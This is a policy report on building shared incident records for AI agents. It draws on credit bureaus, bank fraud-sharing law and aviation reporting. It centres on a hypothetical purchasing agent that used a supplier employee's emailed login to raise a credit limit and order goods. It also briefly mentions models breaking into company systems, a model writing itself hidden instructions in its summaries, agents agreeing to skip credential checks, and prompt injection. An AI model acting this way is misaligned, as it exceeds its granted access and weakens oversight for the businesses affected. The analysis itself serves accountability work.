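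More data will not always reveal what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with full access to the system, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and his co-authors apply their framework to EchoLeak using only public information, so we don't yet know how often investigators with complete data would agree on a cause.

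### Choices from other industries' reporting systems

Wei and Heim identify seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects most of the other choices. Few systems both help people learn and hold companies to account, and Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each goal.

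Incidents involving agents can be hard to classify. Wei and Heim distinguish safety incidents, in which an AI system harms outsiders, from security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the AI system, and from a third type that concerns people's rights. If the purchasing agent followed text planted by an attacker, the event was a security incident that became a safety incident. If it followed a careless instruction from the retailer, it was only a safety incident. The retailer won't know which happened when it first reports the incident, so sending the two types to different places would misdirect some reports. Wei and Heim mostly leave security incidents out of their study, so their lessons may fit hijacked agents less well.

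The case for including near misses is strong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If the supplier had already cancelled the salesperson's login, the agent's attempt would have failed, but the retailer could have learned just as much from it. A threshold based on financial loss would exclude that attempt, and might exclude the successful login too if the supplier reversed the order in time. A list of acts, such as SAFE's, covers the successful login regardless of the loss. But each act needs a clear definition so that members don't report every failed password.

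An entry should also accept evidence from more than one company. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. The supplier and the retailer would likewise hold different evidence. The record needs to join their reports, or readers will count one break-in as two. Because the evidence is split, full anonymity also suits this kind of record poorly, since investigators have to be able to go back to the retailer and ask for the trace.

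Wei and Heim also think phased reporting may suit serious AI incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and amendments as the investigation proceeds. The first report can then list the cause as unknown.

### An entry for the purchasing agent

Suppose that the retailer and the supplier file jointly three days after the event. They might write:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 3 November 2026, between 02:14 and 02:31, a retailer's purchasing agent logged in to a supplier's ordering system with a login issued to a supplier employee. The supplier had not authorised this. The agent raised the retailer's credit limit from £50,000 to £80,000, ordered £62,000 of goods, and opened a page of three other retailers' prices. |
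| Evidence | The supplier's access log and the retailer's trace, including tool calls, reasoning and the email that contained the login. The retailer is keeping the full trace. Missing: the developer's change log, and copies of two web pages that the agent read. |
| Confidence | Event: high, because two companies' logs agree. Cause: low, because nobody has tested an explanation. |
| Suspected cause | Not established. The agent had access to the buying team's whole mailbox, and its instructions included "make sure the order goes through tonight". The reporting firms have not ruled out planted text in the two web pages or a flaw in the model. |
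| Severity | Moderate. The agent saw confidential prices. The supplier cancelled the order at 09:00 and lost no money. |
| Environment | Live system, not a test. The agent ran unattended. The entry gives the versions of the model and the surrounding software. |
| Status | Open. First report, filed 6 November. The supplier has cancelled the login, and the retailer has cut off the agent's access to the mailbox. |

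The confidence field has two ratings because the evidence for the event is much better than the evidence for its cause. The retailer's logs, for example, can be excellent evidence that a login happened but poor evidence of why. British fraud investigators already separate their ratings in a similar way. The Government Counter Fraud Profession's *Standard for Fraud Intelligence Practitioner* (2024) includes a grading scheme called 3x5x2, which has three grades for how reliable a source is, five for how the source came to know the information, and two for how others may handle it. Investigators can therefore record that a reliable informant passed on a rumour.

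A one-line entry in place of the table might read, "Agent stole an employee's password to get around a credit limit." Each part of that sentence has some support, but "stole" rules out the possibility that the agent treated the emailed login as one it was allowed to use, and "to get around" states a purpose that nobody has established. A reader would take the whole line as a finding and probably blame the model.

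Keeping the fields separate also lets the companies revise the explanation without casting doubt on the event. Suppose the retailer reruns the task in a copy of the two systems, with the same model version and the same mailbox. The agent uses the salesperson's login in 17 of 20 runs with the original instructions, and in 2 of 20 after the retailer deletes the sentence about getting the order through. The retailer can now name that instruction as a main cause, with moderate confidence, without changing the event field. The two remaining cases suggest that the model also contributed, and the developer should hear about them.

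A shared record can therefore require evidence of what happened that meets Cifas's standard, since access logs will often provide it. It can accept a suspicion about the cause, if labelled as one, as US banks do when they warn each other. Companies could then file without a long investigation and without accusing anyone of more than the evidence supports.

The labels help only if readers see them. A firm that checks thousands of agents will use software, which could easily reduce the entry to "unauthorised access: yes". The record's operator could make that less likely by returning the confidence and status fields with every search result, and by leaving suspected causes out of screening searches until someone has tested them.

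## Working out which agent, model or company an entry is about

The retailer and the supplier have recorded what the purchasing agent did and how sure they are. They have not yet settled which agent, model or company the entry is about, and another supplier that searches the record will want to know whether it concerns the agent now asking for an account. Credit bureaus face the same kind of question whenever a lender sends an update, and they attach some records to the wrong person even though they deal only with people.

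### How a credit bureau finds the right file

A lender's monthly report to a credit bureau gives each borrower's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, where the lender has them. The bureau's software compares these details with the bureau's existing files and adds the account to the file that fits best. In 2012 each of the three big US bureaus held more than 200 million files and received updates on about 1.3 billion accounts a month, so software had to do nearly all the matching.

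Credit bureaus' matching software cannot require records to match exactly, because people move house, marry, and apply for one card as Elizabeth and the next as Beth. If the matching rule is too strict, one person's debts end up in two files, and a lender who sees only one of them underestimates what the person owes. A rule that is too loose puts two people's debts in one "mixed file", which is a particular risk for a father and son with the same name and address. Lenders are the bureaus' paying customers and lose money on debts they cannot see, so the bureaus have a reason to prefer loose rules.

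The National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019) criticised the credit bureaus for accepting partial matches of Social Security numbers. One of its examples is Tammy Brown of North Carolina, whose credit reports showed the bankruptcy of another Tammy Brown, in Indiana. According to her complaint, she repeatedly disputed the error with the bureaus before suing all three in 2016.

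Matching on names alone is looser still. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), cites a court's figure of more than 125,000 David Smiths in the United States. Mismatches are more likely for Hispanic people, because 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for the non-Hispanic white population. The CFPB concluded that name-only matching breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The CFPB (2025) withdrew the opinion in May 2025 along with many other guidance documents, but the requirement is still in the Act, and a federal appeals court had already applied it to name-only matching in 2010.

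Stricter matching rules exclude more records. From July 2017, the three credit bureaus accepted a public record only if it included a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth. Court records seldom include Social Security numbers. The National Consumer Law Center reports that stricter standards for public records removed over 90% of lawsuit records and half of tax liens from credit reports. Many of the removed records had presumably been matched to the right person.

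### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2002, the credit bureau TransUnion introduced a product that later led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). For businesses that paid extra, TransUnion compared each customer's name with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. Its software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion had other details it could have used.

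Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, sued TransUnion in 2005 after it sent a car dealership a report that linked her to Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to completely revamp its business practices. The judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion began to require an exact match of names and to call people "potential" matches, but it still did not compare birth dates.

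In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The salesman refused because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife had to buy the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the copy it sent did not mention the alert. In a separate letter the next day, TransUnion told him that he was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute it. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

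Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or over $60 million altogether. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court then ruled, by five votes to four, that most of the class could not sue for damages in federal court, because a plaintiff there must have suffered a concrete harm. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members. The Court held that the harm to these people resembled defamation, and that it was no defense that "potential match" was literally true. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files. The Court compared such an alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.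 Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress had given each person a right to accurate handling of their file, and that they could sue simply because that right had been violated.

Under this ruling, a person falsely named in a shared record cannot claim damages in federal court if no outsider has read the entry and it has done no other harm. The person may still ask a judge to order a correction if the risk of harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". State courts may be more open to such claims. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a law review critique of the ruling, notes that state courts do not have the same restrictions but expects federal reasoning to influence them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects only individuals, so a developer or deployer would have to sue under another law and, in federal court, meet the same test of concrete harm.

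The operator of a shared record therefore gains most by checking a match before anybody reads the entry. It should also log every reader. The 6,332 people argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports in the other 39 months for which they sought damages, but they lost this point because they had not proved it. Listed parties would have the same difficulty proving who had read their entries, since only the operator can know who has searched for them. Members have good reason to insist on a log, because an operator that kept none would be harder to sue.

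Software will do much of the reading, which makes the ruling harder to apply. The plaintiffs also argued that TransUnion's own staff and mailing contractors counted as readers. The court rejected this partly because they raised it too late and partly because they lacked evidence that anyone had read the files rather than merely processed them. If a supplier's software turns away the retailer's agent because of a false entry, perhaps no human will ever read the entry. The retailer would still lose an order, and that financial loss is a concrete harm in itself.

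### Six layers that an entry could name

TransUnion at least knew that it was looking for a person. An entry about the purchasing agent could attach to any of six layers.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Who bears the burden if the entry wrongly attaches here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer can update it; the retailer can switch to another | Days to months for an update, minutes for a switch | The developer and every other deployer of that version |
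| Surrounding software | The company that wrote it, which may be an outside vendor | Hours to weeks | The vendor's other customers |
| Instructions | The retailer, and the developer for any standing instructions of its own | Minutes | Other firms that use the same template safely |
| Deployer | The retailer's owners, by trading through a new company | Days to weeks | The retailer's staff and its other agents |
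| User | The retailer, by giving the task to another buyer | Minutes | An employee who made an ordinary request |
| Account | The supplier, which issues and cancels logins | Minutes | The owner of the login |

Investigators see the account first, and it can be the most misleading layer. The supplier's log would record its own salesperson as having raised a credit limit at 2 a.m., so a firm that matched on the login would list the salesperson. Cifas's members have the same problem with stolen identities.

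Investigators can also mistake a fault in an agent's instructions for a fault in its model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how a May 2025 change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An entry against the model would have identified the wrong source, and an entry against the instructions would have been out of date as soon as xAI rewrote them.

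### One model with 10,000 deployers

Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model, and the retailer is the only one that gave its agent a mailbox containing somebody else's login. If the entry is recorded against the model, and each of the other 9,999 deployers spends £100 answering suppliers' questions about it, the retailer's mistake costs them £999,900 in total. If the entry is recorded against the retailer, they pay nothing. But if the model is at fault, anyone who deals with the other 9,999 deployers gets no warning from an entry against the retailer.

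The number of reports can help separate these cases. Suppose a flaw in the model caused such an incident at one deployer in 100 each year, and firms reported one incident in 20. The record would then receive about five reports a year, and the chance of it receiving one or none would be only about 4%. A single report in a full year therefore suggests that the retailer's set-up was to blame. The operator can only reason this way if it knows roughly how many deployers use the model and what share of incidents they report. Today's public databases have neither figure.

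A single report would also be consistent with a flaw in the model that appears only under rare conditions, such as when an agent is under pressure to finish and has access to someone else's login. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) allows for such cases. It suggests that a record could attach incidents to one running copy of a system, a user, one or all versions of the system, every copy that shares some property, or a pairing such as hospitals and one version of GPT-4.

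The purchasing entry could therefore name "this model version with access to a shared mailbox". If 300 of the 10,000 deployers run the model that way, the entry covers only those 300, and they can stop matching it by narrowing the agent's access. Naming the combination is probably fairest when investigators suspect an interaction between layers, but a supplier can use such an entry only if it can find out how an unfamiliar agent is set up.

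### Identifiers for agents

Most agents have no equivalent of a car's number plate. A service may recognise the account an agent uses, but other services can't identify the agent from that account. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and its deployer.

Chan and colleagues described what such an ID might contain. It would include a unique string, half identifying the system and half identifying the "instance", which is roughly a single chat session or run of an agent. It would also include attributes, such as documentation, a link to past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. If an agent making scam calls divided the work among sub-agents at several companies, investigators could follow the agents' IDs back to the user who started the first agent.

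An ID also has to be hard to fake. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks:

- Someone alters an ID on its way to the reader.
- Someone invents an ID and claims that a trusted company issued it.
- Someone attaches another agent's genuine ID to their own agent.

Encrypted connections stop the first attack, and digital signatures stop the second. An agent signs a message with a secret number, its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats these keys as the main basis for trusting an agent's identity. The third attack is harder to stop because the ID must be tied to what a particular agent sends.

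A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed the message, but not which model wrote it or whether the key was stolen. An agent that used a salesperson's login might well use another agent's key if it found one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) lists theft among the limits of agent IDs. It also warns that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations against users who lack the means to defend themselves, and says investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive. A signature is far better evidence than a name, but investigators should still check it against the trace.

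Signed credentials are already in use for shopping and web traffic. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, shopping agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them apart from unknown bots. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a method of signing web requests that the network company Cloudflare helped develop. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the user signs a statement of what the agent may buy. A merchant can learn from these credentials who vouches for an agent or what it may do, but not how it has behaved elsewhere. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends using one credential for identity and authority and a separate document for reliability.

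No common standard for identifying agents exists yet. The same paper reports that the US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity, and that companies selling agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. *AI Identity* (2026) describes several candidates. One is MCP-I, which extends portable signed credentials to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Its makers donated it to an industry foundation in March 2026. Another is TRAIL, a draft with separate types of identifier for organisations, agents, and identities that nobody else has vouched for.

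Until one of these becomes standard, the same agent may appear under a different name on each platform. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet, and recommends a way of translating between them. Companies sharing records would need that translation, or they could file separate entries about the same agent without noticing.

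Adoption of agent IDs has other gaps. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents were supposed to verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the check, so ordinary software should do the checking instead, in a way agents can't bypass. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for such users, like the one that issues security certificates to websites. That would help honest hobbyists, but it would also let anyone get a new identity for free.

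### What free identities do to a record

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online communities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet repeatedly in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everybody can see the past behaviour linked to a name, but anybody can freely take a new one. Cheaters therefore escape their bad records, and nobody can tell a returning cheater from an honest newcomer.

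The only penalty left for a cheater who takes a new name is worse treatment as a newcomer. Let *g* be the gain from cheating once, *F* the cost of a new name, and *D* the value of being known and trusted instead of new. Cheating is not worthwhile if *D* + *F* is at least *g*. When new names are free, *D* alone must be at least *g*, and honest newcomers are treated worse too because they look the same as returning cheaters. Friedman and Resnick showed that if a few players will misbehave whatever the incentives, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than treating all newcomers worse in this way.

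These dues could be heavy for agents. Suppose a dishonest deployer can gain £1,000 by misusing a login, and a new agent identifier is free. Suppliers would have to withhold at least £1,000 worth of trust from every new identifier, perhaps by setting low credit limits. An honest retailer that started 50 new agents a week would face these dues 50 times a week. If each identifier were linked to the retailer's verified identity, the retailer would face them only once, and its new agents would inherit its record, good or bad.

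Friedman and Resnick proposed either charging for new names or having a trusted intermediary issue each person one permanent name without revealing who the person is. Neither remedy fits AI agents well. A fee high enough to deter fraud would also deter small firms. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that schemes guaranteeing one account per person do not settle what makes an agent unique, which has to depend on its model, its operator and its declared capabilities.

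Of those three, the deployer is usually the best place for a screening entry. A deployer can switch models or redescribe an agent's capabilities in minutes, but it takes longer to replace a company that has a bank account and a trading history. A large developer would find it even harder to change its identity, but an entry against it would burden thousands of innocent deployers. A determined fraudster can still set up a new company, so suppliers will need to be somewhat wary of new deployers, as banks are wary of customers with no credit history.

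### When an entry should lapse

US credit bureaus generally drop late payments from their reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. A fixed period is a crude rule even for people, and with agents, time matters less than what has changed since the incident.

Chan and colleagues think a system's identifier should change whenever its underlying model does. A fine-tuned version, meaning one trained further for a particular purpose, should get its own identifier with a link to the original. These rules would stop an old entry from automatically applying to a new model. But if a new version number were enough to clear an entry, developers could escape a bad record by releasing a trivial update.

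A better rule would be to stop using an entry for screening once the responsible layer has changed and a test shows that the behaviour has gone. If the retailer's instruction caused the agent to misuse the login, rewriting the instruction might clear the entry, but a new model version should not. If nobody knows the cause, the operator could mark the entry "set-up changed since the event" until someone reruns the task. The rule would also need a final expiry date, perhaps a year, because some small firms cannot afford a test. After that, the entry could stay in a learning record, since the lesson about mailboxes remains useful.

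The test has to include enough runs. In the retailer's imagined rerun, the agent still misused the login in 2 of 20 runs under the corrected instructions. Suppose the developer then updates the model, and 20 more runs produce no misuse. A model that still misused the login 10% of the time would pass a 20-run test about once in eight attempts, but it would pass a 60-run test less than once in 500.

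Members also have to know when a model has changed. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its behaviour and risks. For a shared record to work, developers would have to announce every update, including small ones, and deployers would have to state which version they run. Old versions can also stay in use for years, especially open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. An entry about an old version should stay attached to it for as long as people run it, even if the developer has fixed the fault in a newer one.

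## Protecting firms from liability when they share

The retailer and the supplier can now describe what the purchasing agent did and identify the set-up involved. Before they file an entry, their lawyers will ask who could sue over it and who could use it as evidence. Financial firms have laws that answer these questions, though with more gaps than banks would like.

### What a report can cost the firm that files it

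If the supplier reports that the retailer's agent stole a password, and other suppliers then drop the retailer, the retailer can sue for defamation. The developer can also sue if the entry blames its model. Truth is a defence, and British and American courts also give some protection to honest warnings between people with a legitimate interest in them. But the supplier would have to argue this in court at its own expense. An entry that records only what is in the logs and marks the cause as unknown leaves much less to sue over.

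Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. Business agreements often require each side to keep the other's information confidential, and that duty could cover the retailer's prompts and the contents of its mailbox. The supplier may owe the same duty to the three other retailers whose prices the agent opened. Anyone whose personal details appear in the trace may also have a privacy claim.

The retailer has a different worry, because it is reporting on itself. Its report would show that it let an agent read a whole mailbox and told it to get the order through that night. The supplier could quote the report in a claim for damages, and a regulator could quote it in an enforcement case. A promise of confidentiality from the record's operator would not prevent this, since courts and agencies can generally order the operator to hand over the report.

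AI developers now have a concrete reason to worry about regulators. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law. It had started the investigation that summer and, according to CBS News, wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Both companies had publicly admitted in July that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The timing does not show that the admissions led to the subpoenas, since the FTC could have learned about the Hugging Face break-in from the news. But a lawyer at another developer will probably advise waiting to report a break-in that nobody outside the company has noticed.

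*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges experts raised. Those experts saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

### How a US bank earns its safe harbor

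Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, gives American banks a safe harbor for warning each other. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, runs the scheme. The regulation, which appears in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sets conditions that a bank has to meet in order:

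1. It must be eligible. The scheme is open to financial institutions that have to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and to associations made up entirely of such institutions. FinCEN can exclude whole classes of them.
2. It must register by sending FinCEN a notice, which lasts one year.
3. Before sharing, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has registered too. It can look at FinCEN's list or ask the institution directly.
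4. It may use what it receives only to identify or report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.
5. It must keep the information secure and confidential. The procedures that US banks already use for customers' private data are sufficient.

A bank that does all this is not liable to anyone for the disclosure, or for failing to tell the customer about it. The protection covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts, so it should defeat a claim for defamation or breach of confidence. If a warning leads a bank to suspect money laundering and the bank has a duty to report suspicious activity, it must still file a report with the government. It may not show that report to other banks or reveal that it exists, except to banks that are filing jointly with it.

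The safe harbor covers only the sharing, so a customer who loses an account can still challenge the decision to close it. A bank also loses protection to the extent that it breaks the conditions on registration, checking, use or security. As the regulation is worded, this applies only to the bank's own failures, so if a bank checks the list and shares a warning that the recipient then leaks, it is the recipient that loses protection.

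AI companies cannot share information under Section 314(b), which is open only to financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes and to associations made up entirely of such institutions. Nvidia does not have to run such a programme, so an alliance that includes it would not qualify. Morrison Foerster lists fraud connected with unauthorised access to a computer among the crimes the section covers, so two banks could probably use it to warn each other about a company whose agent logs in with stolen passwords, but neither could use it to warn the lamp supplier.

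### What FinCEN's fact sheet changed in June 2026

The regulation covers money laundering and terrorist activity and does not use the word "fraud". In its fact sheet of 12 June 2026, FinCEN says banks may still share information when they suspect only fraud. Money laundering means dealing in the proceeds of certain crimes, which US law calls "specified unlawful activities", and these include mail, wire and bank fraud. FinCEN reasons that a bank that suspects fraud therefore has grounds to suspect an activity that may involve laundering.

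The 2020 edition of FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* already said that banks did not have to identify specific proceeds of a crime before sharing information. The edition that replaced it explicitly applies this to fraud and confirms that banks may share in real time, by phone or through an electronic platform. *Beyond AML*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, adds that banks can share decisions to close an account and the research behind them. The recipient does not need any known link to the customer, so a bank can warn every other registered bank about a fraudster before the fraudster applies to any of them.

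Sharing abroad is more restricted. The safe harbor covers sharing with a foreign bank, even the sender's own subsidiary, only if that bank meets the same definition of a financial institution and the sender checks that it has registered. McDermott warns that banks also need to consider US financial privacy law and state law before sending anything overseas. An exchange for AI agent records would have to deal with cross-border sharing almost immediately, since an agent's developer, deployer and victim can easily be in three different countries.

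A fact sheet is also weaker protection than a statute. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that guidance does not bind as a law or regulation does, although Das thought the document gave banks much of the clarity they wanted. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, pointed out that the statute protects sharing about money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that no court has tested the safe harbor. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A later administration could also withdraw the fact sheet, as the CFPB withdrew its opinion on name-only matching in 2025. Banks have asked Congress to add fraud to the law. Even then, a customer could sue, and the bank would have to pay lawyers to show that the safe harbor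 applies.

Regulators are encouraging banks to use the scheme. On 9 July, OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, pointed banks to the fact sheet, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent a similar letter the same day. Sidley expects that examiners may start asking banks whether their sharing policies are too narrow. If they do, banks will find it harder to stay out of the scheme, even though it will remain voluntary in law.

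### Conditions that other countries and credit law attach

In Britain, a bank's duty of confidence to its customers has long discouraged it from warning other firms about them. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 removes that obstacle in two situations. A bank can share information if another regulated firm has asked for it because it believes the bank can help it deal with economic crime. A bank can also share information if it has already decided to refuse the customer a product, restrict one or end the relationship because of a concern about economic crime. For some kinds of firm, the Act also covers warnings sent through an intermediary, which allows them to use a shared database. Data protection law still applies in full.

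The condition about acting first is useful because a bank that has to give up the customer's business before warning others has a reason to be fairly sure. The same condition would work for agents. The lamp supplier could earn protection for its entry by first cutting off the purchasing agent's access.

Singapore started from a stricter position, because a bank there commits a crime if it discloses customer information without legal permission. In 2023 its parliament passed a law permitting banks to share information through COSMIC, the platform run by the central bank. What a bank may share depends on how suspicious the customer looks. If certain warning signs appear, it may ask another bank about the customer. If the signs are stronger, it may volunteer information. If they are serious and the bank has decided to reject or drop the customer, it may place an alert on the platform's watchlist.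 The law shields banks from civil claims if they shared in good faith and with reasonable care.

American credit law is more forgiving of mistakes. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person generally cannot sue a firm for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over what it told a credit bureau, unless the information was false and the firm acted with malice or intent to injure. This qualified immunity protects a lender that carelessly reports a paid debt as unpaid from those claims. Congress gave firms this protection in 1970 in return for letting people see their files, and it later gave people a separate right to sue a lender that fails to investigate a dispute properly. Courts still disagree about how the immunity fits with another part of the Act that overrides state laws. The immunity would not help much with AI agents, because it blocks claims by individuals, and a developer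 that sued over a false entry would be a company.

### The 2015 cybersecurity act, in force until 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the US law closest to what an exchange for agent incidents needs. Companies in any industry can use it, and it covers what they share with each other as well as with the government. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists its main protections: companies are not liable for sharing information about cyber threats in the way the act allows, they get an antitrust exemption, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information before sharing. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act preserves legal privilege and limits how regulators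 can use what companies share, which bears directly on the retailer's worry about its own report.

The act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress has kept it in force with short extensions, most recently in September (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, which would close both gaps, but a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 could not have counted on a retroactive renewal.

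The act has support from both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the Senate deadlock over renewal to Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee and will not accept a long renewal without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

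The lapses also offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings about attacks, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and firms may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act. Still, companies with established habits and contracts would plausibly carry on while newcomers hesitated, and almost every company that might report on AI agents is a newcomer.

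It is unclear how much of an agent incident the act covers, because Congress wrote it before agents existed and it does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, a way of copying models that the largest developers already warn each other about. The act protects information about threats to computer systems, such as a method of getting past a security control. In the purchasing case, that should include the fact that an agent found an employee's login in a mailbox and used it. The retailer's instructions, and the rerun that identified them as a main cause, are harder to classify. So is OpenAI's discovery that a model had been writing instructions to itself in its summaries, since nobody's system was under attack. Coverage is therefore least clear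 for the reasons behind an agent's behavior, the information a learning record needs most.

### What SAFE could do by contract

SAFE's sponsors are assuming that companies will take part without a safe harbor, because the security industry already has a culture of sharing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies on a draft. But the companies were reacting before any of them had to file a damaging report, and the three developers with the most to disclose had not joined.

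SAFE could create some protection without waiting for Congress. In its membership agreement, members could promise not to sue each other over honest reports and permit each other to share information that their contracts with one another would otherwise require them to keep secret. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers make a similar promise to outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. If the retailer and the supplier were both members, the agreement would address most of the supplier's worries. It would not bind anyone outside SAFE, including the three other retailers, the employee whose login was in the trace, and the FTC.

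Legislation could protect companies more widely, but the proposals so far mostly concern reports to the government. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a US bill that would renew the 2015 act through 2035 and require AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A legal duty to report makes confidentiality less of an obstacle, since contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires. But it makes self-incrimination a bigger concern, because the report goes directly to the authorities.

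### The bargain behind NASA's aviation reports

SAFE's sponsors say they are copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but they have left out the feature that persuades pilots to use it, which is that the agency collecting the reports cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, set up its own reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes names and other identifying details from the reports.

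The FAA also promised not to use the reports as evidence in enforcement cases. If it learns of a violation some other way, it promised to waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days, though it may still record the violation. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not show that the pilot was unqualified, and was the pilot's first in five years. Neither promise covers crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached.

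A similar bargain for AI agents would therefore protect companies less than they might hope. The Hugging Face break-in did real damage and would probably count as an accident, so OpenAI would not be protected. The bargain would be more likely to cover a model that searched public code for exposed passwords but never used one. The five-year rule also suits companies badly, because a company running thousands of agents could use up its one waiver in a week, whereas a pilot may go a whole career without a violation. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies, in which it generally forgoes a fine if the company reports a violation before the FAA finds it and then fixes the cause. This approach would probably suit AI developers better. In either version, only the agency that could impose the penalty can offer to waive it, and SAFE's draft admits government agencies only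 as observers.

| Scheme | Main condition for protection | What it protects against | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b) | Both institutions have registered, and the purpose is a permitted one | Claims over the sharing, under federal or state law or a contract | Whether courts will agree that it covers fraud |
| British Act of 2023 | Another firm asked, or the bank has already acted against the customer | Claims for breach of confidence | Data protection claims |
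| COSMIC | Warning signs above a threshold, good faith and reasonable care | Penalties for breaking bank secrecy; civil claims over the sharing | Sharing outside the platform |
| US credit law | No malice or intent to injure | Individuals' claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and negligence | Claims by companies |
| 2015 cybersecurity act | The information concerns a cyber threat and omits personal details | Claims over the sharing; some uses by regulators | Whether it covers an agent's training and instructions |
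| NASA's system | Inadvertent violation, reported within ten days | The FAA's fine or suspension | Crimes, accidents and private lawsuits |

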